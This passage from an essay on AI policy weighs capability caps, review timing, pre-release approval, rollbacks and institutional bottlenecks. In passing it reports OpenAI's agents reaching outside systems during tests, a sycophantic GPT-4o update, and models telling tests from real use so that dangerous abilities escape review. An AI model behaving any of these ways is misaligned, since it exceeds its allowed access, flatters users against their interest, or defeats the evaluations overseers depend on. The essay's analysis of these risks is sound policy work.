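Researchers are also trying to notice harms to ordinary users sooner. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for descriptions of harm from AI. The model marked 575,000 posts. The researchers sorted these into 47 kinds of harm and tracked how each changed over time. They checked 50 of the marked posts, and about 35 described such harm. Reddit users are also younger, more male and more American than the public. The method is therefore better for spotting a new kind of complaint than for counting victims. It would not have caught the agents, because no ordinary user saw what they were doing.

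### Keeping a weakness secret while people prepare

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

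The companies created this delay deliberately, to give people time to replace the weak cryptography before attackers learn to exploit it. Replacements already exist in the "post-quantum" standards, which were designed to withstand future quantum computers and use different mathematics without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

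Most organisations will take longer. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the American standards agency's plan for the change. The milestones for federal systems are 2030 for the methods computers use to agree on secret keys and 2031 for digital signatures, and the agency will disallow the old algorithms only after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

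The secret may not last that long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third with similar models could too. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that somebody hostile makes the same discovery, the chance that it happens is about 30 per cent by the end of June 2027 (1 − 0.95⁷) and about 92 per cent by the end of 2030 (1 − 0.95⁴⁹). On these assumptions, secrecy gives fairly good protection to an organisation that moves in seven months and very little to one that takes four years.

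Secrecy also does nothing for messages that an adversary has already recorded. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's most sensitive networks, warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports. They can store the messages and read them once they can break the encryption. Old encryption is therefore adequate only if

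years until migration + years the data must stay secret < years until attackers can break it.

If a hospital migrates in four years and its records must stay private for another ten, the old encryption has to hold for fourteen. Migration protects new records but can't make anyone forget an old one. (This matters less if the weaknesses affect only signatures, which prove who sent a message and do not hide its contents.)

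Withholding the details also caused problems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the confusion before the announcement. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate speed-up in the switch to new encryption, and said this was partly because of what AI companies had told it in private. On the same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in security companies rose. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) attributes increasingly dire speculation to the lack of detail. Nobody had said which algorithms were affected, or whether the discoveries broke them or only weakened the mathematics behind them. Without this information, an organisation can't easily decide which of its systems to replace first.

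A week of confusion still seems acceptable, because the companies can publish the methods later but could not withdraw them once published. Publishing was less risky in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, because neither attack affected systems in use. Publishing also let other people check the work. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that anyone can test an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code for a few hours, while subtler results often need human experts to check them.

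In a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thought in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms and new attacks could help people choose sound replacements. The December discoveries support his view, since defenders would have been far worse off without finished standards to move to. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, draws the related lesson that organisations should be able to change algorithms easily and not rely on any one of them. This matches Collingridge's advice to prefer technology whose mistakes people can fix cheaply. By contrast, the NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

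### Publishing the time to build and the time to check

Rikard Rosenbacke and his co-authors propose in *Who Can Say No?* that developers publish two numbers for each new generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents it decided in advance.

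Suppose a developer builds a new model every four months, and one team needs six months to check each. The team finishes the first review in month 10, two months after the second model is ready, and the second review in month 16, four months after the third model is ready. The backlog, which Rosenbacke and his co-authors call review debt, keeps growing. A second team would stop it from growing, but the developer would still finish each new model two months before the previous one had been fully checked.

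Neither number measures a model's safety, because the length of a review does not determine its quality, and checking a model need not take less time than building it. Under the proposal, each developer would therefore also say in advance what it must finish before taking the next big step, such as resolving specific doubts about the previous model. This would bind the developer to a decision it made before it was in a hurry, just as an exchange sets its rules for trading halts in advance.

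A developer could easily manipulate these numbers by starting to count building time late or by defining the review too narrowly to include the hard questions. The proposal therefore has an outside supervisor time both the building and the review, keep the raw records, and publish any change in the counting rules. No such supervisor exists yet, so developers would at first time themselves and publish their definitions.

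The review may also be getting less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability can go undetected before release. Giving reviewers more time helps only if their tests can detect such abilities.

Still, publishing the numbers would take little effort and would not require anyone to slow down. It would also give outsiders evidence about whether checking is falling behind, which they now have to guess from incidents.

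### Limits on how capable a model may become

OpenAI proposed a stronger measure in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even a well-behaved system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The plan resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, except that in their model a regulator enforces the cap.

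Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a measure for such a limit. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next fragment of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76. Those figures correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1.

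Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with the company's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers. In his example, cited in the Rupture Brief, the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.

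Kaplan also worries that a cap on the first stage would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The companies' figures are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own private code. A developer that wanted to stay under a limit could make its model look weaker by choosing code that is harder to predict.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress such a cap would leave. He studied models that anyone can download and found that those with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best models overall (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If the same held for the leading companies under a cap, a year's progress would take about 23 months. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies unable to improve the first stage would put more effort into the others, and Ivanov is unsure that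 his result applies to the leading companies. Even so, an extra eleven months would be valuable if developers used them to improve their monitoring.

### Rivals who do not slow down

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the world safer. Rosenbacke and his co-authors accept this argument and note that money adds to the pressure not to slow down. They cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Such commitments are the entrenchment Collingridge described, and they have developed within a few years.

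How much rivals affect the benefit of stopping work depends on where the danger comes from. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its top models in September, which Altman and Brockman said came "at a real competitive cost". If its own agents were breaking into other companies' systems, stopping them prevented harm regardless of what rivals did. Searching for cryptographic weaknesses is different because an attacker can use a weakness no matter who finds it. If Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped looking, another developer might have found the same weaknesses and told nobody.

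### Government approval before release

Some bills before the US Congress would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies have needed FDA approval since 1962. This would give the decision to someone who does not profit from the launch.

But an AI system can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI's agents gained access to outside systems during tests, so a rule about releases might not have covered them. Rosenbacke and his co-authors want an outside supervisor who could also stop very large training runs and keep agents from operating outside a closed test environment.

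Deciding which updates should need approval is also hard. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each had needed a two-month review, as at the slower end of the FDA's fastest programme, reviewing all five would have taken ten months. If small updates were exempt, OpenAI might not have submitted the faulty one, because it expected the change to be subtle.

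Requiring approval for new AI models would also delay their benefits. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Models that can be used in attacks also help defenders find and repair flaws. Suppose a new model would help defenders prevent 1,000 break-ins a month, and a three-month review has a 10 per cent chance of preventing a mistake that would lead to 20,000 break-ins. The review would prevent 2,000 break-ins on average, but the delay would allow 3,000, so the review would do more harm than good.

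But if some defenders can use the model during the review and prevent two-thirds of the break-ins, the delay allows only 1,000 break-ins, and the review is worthwhile. OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it said it would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This approach depends on choosing the testers well and keeping the model from everyone else.

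### When quick withdrawal is enough

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the faulty update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update led one user in a million each week to do something seriously harmful, that would be 500 people a week, or about 360 in the five days OpenAI took to withdraw it. At the same rate, a product with 5 million users would take about 16 months to reach that total. Correcting a flaw a hundred times faster would therefore offset having a hundred times as many users. If OpenAI had needed two months to withdraw the update, as long as it took to understand the signs from its agents, the total would have been about 4,300.

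Quick withdrawal therefore works well for faults that users notice at once and that stop when the product changes, but badly for gradual ones. If a chatbot slowly makes people more dependent or more extreme in their views, there may be no sudden problem to alert the company, and the only comparison group may be people who do not use chatbots.

Withdrawal also cannot undo what has already left the developer's control.

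| Problem | What the developer can stop or replace | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic update | The update | Decisions people made on its advice |
| Agents in outside systems | The agents' access | Anything they copied or damaged |
| Weak cryptography | Its own use of the old algorithms | Messages that others have recorded |
| Published attack method | Further publication | Copies of the method |

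Withdrawing a product can hurt people who rely on it. Rowe and colleagues found a growing number of posts from people grieving for AI companions that companies had discontinued. This is a reason to withdraw a flawed companion before people become attached to it.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can run a copy. This lets outside researchers study the model and saves users from depending on one company. But if a serious flaw appears, the developer can only publish a better version and ask people to switch, and those who want to misuse the flaw will keep the old one.

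## Whether AI will shorten institutional decisions or wait on them

OpenAI could withdraw its faulty update within days because nobody outside the company had to agree. A planning office or a drug regulator has to consult people, wait for replies and schedule meetings, and AI does not automatically shorten any of that. How much AI speeds up an institution therefore depends largely on which of these steps people decide to keep.

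### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a ministry takes 12 months to approve a project. Its staff spend 4 months on analysis and drafting, and consultation and waiting take the other 8. If AI cuts the first part by 90 per cent, the approval takes

4 × 0.1 + 8 = 8.4 months.

Cutting the approval from 12 months to 8.4 makes it about 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI did the analysis instantly, the approval would still take 8 months because of the consultation and waiting.

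The answer changes a great deal if the ministry also shortens the waiting.

| Consultation and waiting | Total time with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 8 months | 8.4 months | 1.4 times |
| Halved | 4.4 months | 2.7 times |
| Cut by 90 per cent | 1.2 months | 10 times |
| Removed | 0.4 months | 30 times |

AI also makes it more tempting to remove the slow steps. Without AI, a ministry that dropped all consultation and waiting would cut its decision time from 12 months to 4, making it three times as fast. With AI, the same change would cut the time from 8.4 months to 0.4, making it 21 times as fast. AI therefore makes consultation much harder for officials to defend, even though it is as valuable as before.

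Some of the 8 months may be spent in a queue, which protects hardly anyone, and AI could make that wait longer. Suppose an office can decide 100 applications a month and receives 95. If AI makes applications so easy to write that 120 arrive each month, and the office gets no faster, the backlog grows by 20 a month. After a year, 240 applications are waiting, and a new applicant waits an extra 2.4 months.

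### The view that people and organisations will set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products, and each stage has its own speed limit. A developer may train a better model in months, but a hospital still has to buy a product based on it, and doctors have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the most likely course and do not claim to be certain.

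Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the main argument while expecting AI's abilities to continue improving quickly. They criticise AI executives who ignore bottlenecks, but also people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Their example of the second mistake is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They write that AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials will still take years, and they want researchers to also ask how trials could become faster. So although they think institutions provide stability, they do not defend every delay.

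Scientists already face this kind of bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists in Britain and the United States, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. Among those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output.

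A longer list of untested ideas could still be good for science if it lets researchers choose better ones. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses but that many seemed worth considering. The survey recruited scientists from online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a separate OpenAI study, found that 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. However, these respondents had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, and their expectations are weaker evidence than an existing backlog of untested ideas.

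The size of the bottleneck depends on the field. A mathematician can check a proof on a computer, but a biologist who wants to know what a predicted protein does has to make it and test it in living cells. Codreanu expects discovery to speed up most where researchers can test their ideas entirely on a computer.

### The view that competition will remove the slow steps

A bottleneck slows an institution only as long as people keep it. If one company has a manager approve each decision and a rival lets AI decide, the rival may launch products sooner and take the first company's customers. In *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Ryan McManus, who advises company boards, warns cautious executives that their competitors will not wait. McManus is paid to advise on AI, but many executives share the worry. *Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument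 to governments, which also compete with one another.

McManus also describes a company that removed people too early. Ford installed 900 AI inspection cameras, along with automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers. The systems performed worse than hoped, and Ford rehired veterans to train them and mentor younger staff. It later returned to the top of a well-known vehicle quality ranking. Competition helped correct this mistake because Ford itself bore much of the harm. It would have had less reason to reverse course if the harm had fallen on people who were not its customers.

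An institution can also drop a slow step without pressure from rivals. The Australian welfare department had no rivals, but it stopped collecting payroll records from employers because it expected to save money.

The best evidence of acceleration comes from AI companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The figure falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other developers' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

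Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly. METR's staff disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

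METR's estimate contradicts Kapoor and colleagues less than it might seem to. An AI company can test many of its ideas on its own computers without anyone's permission, so it has few of the slow steps that hold back a hospital. The estimate also rests mainly on tasks with clear answers, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

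The estimate matters for correcting harms even if AI spreads slowly through the rest of the economy. If AI improves twice as fast as it used to, it will advance as much during a four-year federal rulemaking on AI as it once did in eight years.

### Eight times as much code

Given a measured speed-up, the bottleneck formula can also show which steps people must have changed. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code a day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much more a researcher at Anthropic gets done.

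Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and review. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could produce only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means that each piece of code no longer needs the same amount of other work. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, although others at METR disagree. One objection is that staff may be using the extra code to try more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

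The rise in code also makes oversight harder. If people spend as many hours reviewing code as they did before, each line gets an eighth as much attention. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automated research could widen this gap by producing more work to check and leaving people with less hands-on knowledge of how the software works.

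AI could also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. But Chan and colleagues note that a company able to check its work may still decide not to, because checking costs money. They therefore recommend that companies record how their researchers divide their time and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions.

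### Slower for AI, faster for medicines

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wanted governments to add checks in one field and remove them in another. He acknowledged that policy is often slow for good reasons, because governments have grave powers they should not use hastily. But he thought AI could go from a toy to something enormously powerful in the several years Congress may take to act.

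Amodei proposed requiring that the largest AI models be tested by qualified outsiders, much as the Federal Aviation Administration requires tests of aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers arrive sooner. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. According to McManus, Amodei published another essay in September that called for a slowdown in AI.

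For medicines, he feared the opposite problem. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he expected AI to "jam or overload" that process with new candidates. He wanted regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. For example, AI predictions of toxicity might replace tests on several animal species, or AI might help researchers choose doses and recruit fewer patients for comparison groups.

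Most of this process takes place before the FDA's final review. Cutting eight months from that review, as the priority vouchers did for several drugs, would shorten a 90-month process to 82 months, making it only 1.1 times as fast. Larger savings would have to come from the trials. Some would be harmless, such as finding patients sooner, but a simulation can safely replace an experiment only if it would reveal the same dangers. A model trained mostly on data from rats, for example, could have missed the danger of thalidomide, although a good model could also show researchers which species to test.

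Treating drugs and AI differently is reasonable. A dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it and their children, and a regulator can usually stop its sale. An AI model can help an attacker harm people who have never used it, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Waiting therefore avoids more harm with AI than with drugs, at least for the most dangerous abilities. Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, and a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a new rival can. Still, his proposal would let the government block his company's products.

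### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying to gradually remove a slow step in prescribing. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review, which depend on how many patients the system has treated.

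| Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Every decision, afterwards |
| After 500 | A sample each week |

The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot lasts twelve months from when the service opens, under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The state does not endorse the technology, and patients who are physically harmed can still use the ordinary legal remedies.

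The early stages are more likely to reveal common mistakes than rare ones. Suppose doctors spot every serious mistake they look at. If the system makes a serious mistake in one of every 100 prescriptions, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one turns up among the first 100 patients (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If it makes one in every 1,000, the chance is about 10 per cent among the first 100 and 39 per cent among the first 500. A system with the lower error rate would probably reach the final stage before doctors found any serious mistakes.

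The weekly sample would then have to find the problem. If the service treats 1,000 new patients a week and gives one of them a bad prescription, doctors who check 50 patients have about a 5 per cent chance each week of seeing the mistake. On average they would take about 20 weeks to find one, and about 20 patients would get a bad prescription in that time. That is probably acceptable for acne creams, because most patients would notice a bad reaction and stop, but not for a drug that could kill them.

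A stage that ends after a set number of patients can also be too short if many people use the service. Doctors would reach the 500th patient in 100 days if five people a day used it, but in two days if 250 did. A bad reaction may take longer than two days to appear, so doctors could stop checking every decision before they had seen how the first patients fared. Adding a minimum time for each stage would prevent this, while the patient count would ensure that doctors had seen enough cases.

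The pilot resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, since its limits loosen as evidence comes in. It also starts with a mild condition and treatments that are easy to stop. The same stages would be much riskier in a welfare agency if the people affected could not tell that a decision was wrong.

### Patches that arrive faster than people can test them

A string of technology failures in November 2026 showed what can happen when AI speeds up one step of a correction but the next step stays as slow as before. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the failures. Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA had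 failures the following week.

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network repair it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused its outage. The connection to AI is clearest for the NSA. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the agency's systems had not come back up properly after staff patched flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

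AI has made such flaws much easier to find. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told Reuters that organisations install emergency patches within hours, "often without the full testing cycle".

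Even if patches are no worse than before, installing this many will cause more failures. Suppose one patch in 1,000 causes an outage. An organisation that installs 60 a month will have an outage about every 17 months, but one that installs 1,200 a month will have more than one a month. If staff skip tests to keep up, the outage rate per patch will also rise.

Testing every patch thoroughly would leave known flaws unpatched for longer. Attackers can study a patch to work out which flaw it fixes, and Google reports that some now use AI to do this. The time available to correct a flaw therefore starts running out when the software maker publishes the patch.

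An organisation could have far fewer patches to install in a hurry if it rushed only those for flaws that attackers are known to have used, and tested more of the others before installing them. By mid-November 2026, people had disclosed about 100,000 software flaws that year, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 per cent. The organisation would sometimes choose wrongly, because nobody knows in advance which flaw attackers will use next.

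### What each outcome does to the correction window

AI could speed up both harmful actions and their correction, only the actions, or neither. In the example from the opening pages, a practice harms 100 people a week, society will tolerate at most 15,600 victims, and correction takes 156 weeks. Here, speeding something up means making it ten times as fast.

| Outcome | Correction window | Correction lag | People harmed |
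|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gets faster | 156 weeks | 156 weeks | 15,600 |
| Everything gets faster | 15.6 weeks | 15.6 weeks | 15,600 |
| Only action gets faster | 15.6 weeks | 156 weeks | 156,000 |

If neither gets faster, the time available to correct harms stays the same, and people miss any benefits a faster institution would have brought. This is the least likely outcome for software, but for now it is the most likely one for anything that needs a long clinical trial.

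If everything gets faster, the victims have only 15.6 weeks to find one another, hire a lawyer and persuade a court. They could hardly do that unless AI also did much of the investigating and judging, which would remove people from the correction as well as from the original decision. Stock exchanges partly avoid this problem because people set the limits in advance and the computer only applies them. Setting limits in advance is much harder for a harm nobody has thought of yet.

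If action gets faster but correction does not, ten times as many people are harmed. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about this uneven acceleration, which is most likely where a company controls the steps that lead to action while courts and legislatures control the correction. A company can remove its own bottlenecks to beat a rival, but a court has no competitor pushing it to speed up, and the law requires many of its steps.

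AI can shorten some parts of a correction without replacing the judge. It can search complaints for a pattern, as researchers have done with Reddit posts, or compare thousands of records to trace a cause. But finding a harm sooner helps less when the institution is slow to act. Robodebt lasted 52 months, and its flaws were public for the last 34. If AI had exposed them on the first day and the government had still taken 34 months to act, the correction would have been only about 1.5 times as fast (52 ÷ 34). An AI system that linked thalidomide to birth defects sooner would have helped far more, because the company withdrew the drug within days of Lenz's warning.

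The American agencies that write federal rules could not have done this calculation in 2009, because they had little data on the separate steps. If staff spend much of the time gathering evidence and writing drafts, AI might save a good deal of that time without shortening the public's chance to comment. An agency that timed each step before buying AI software could check this, and would know which delays it was removing.
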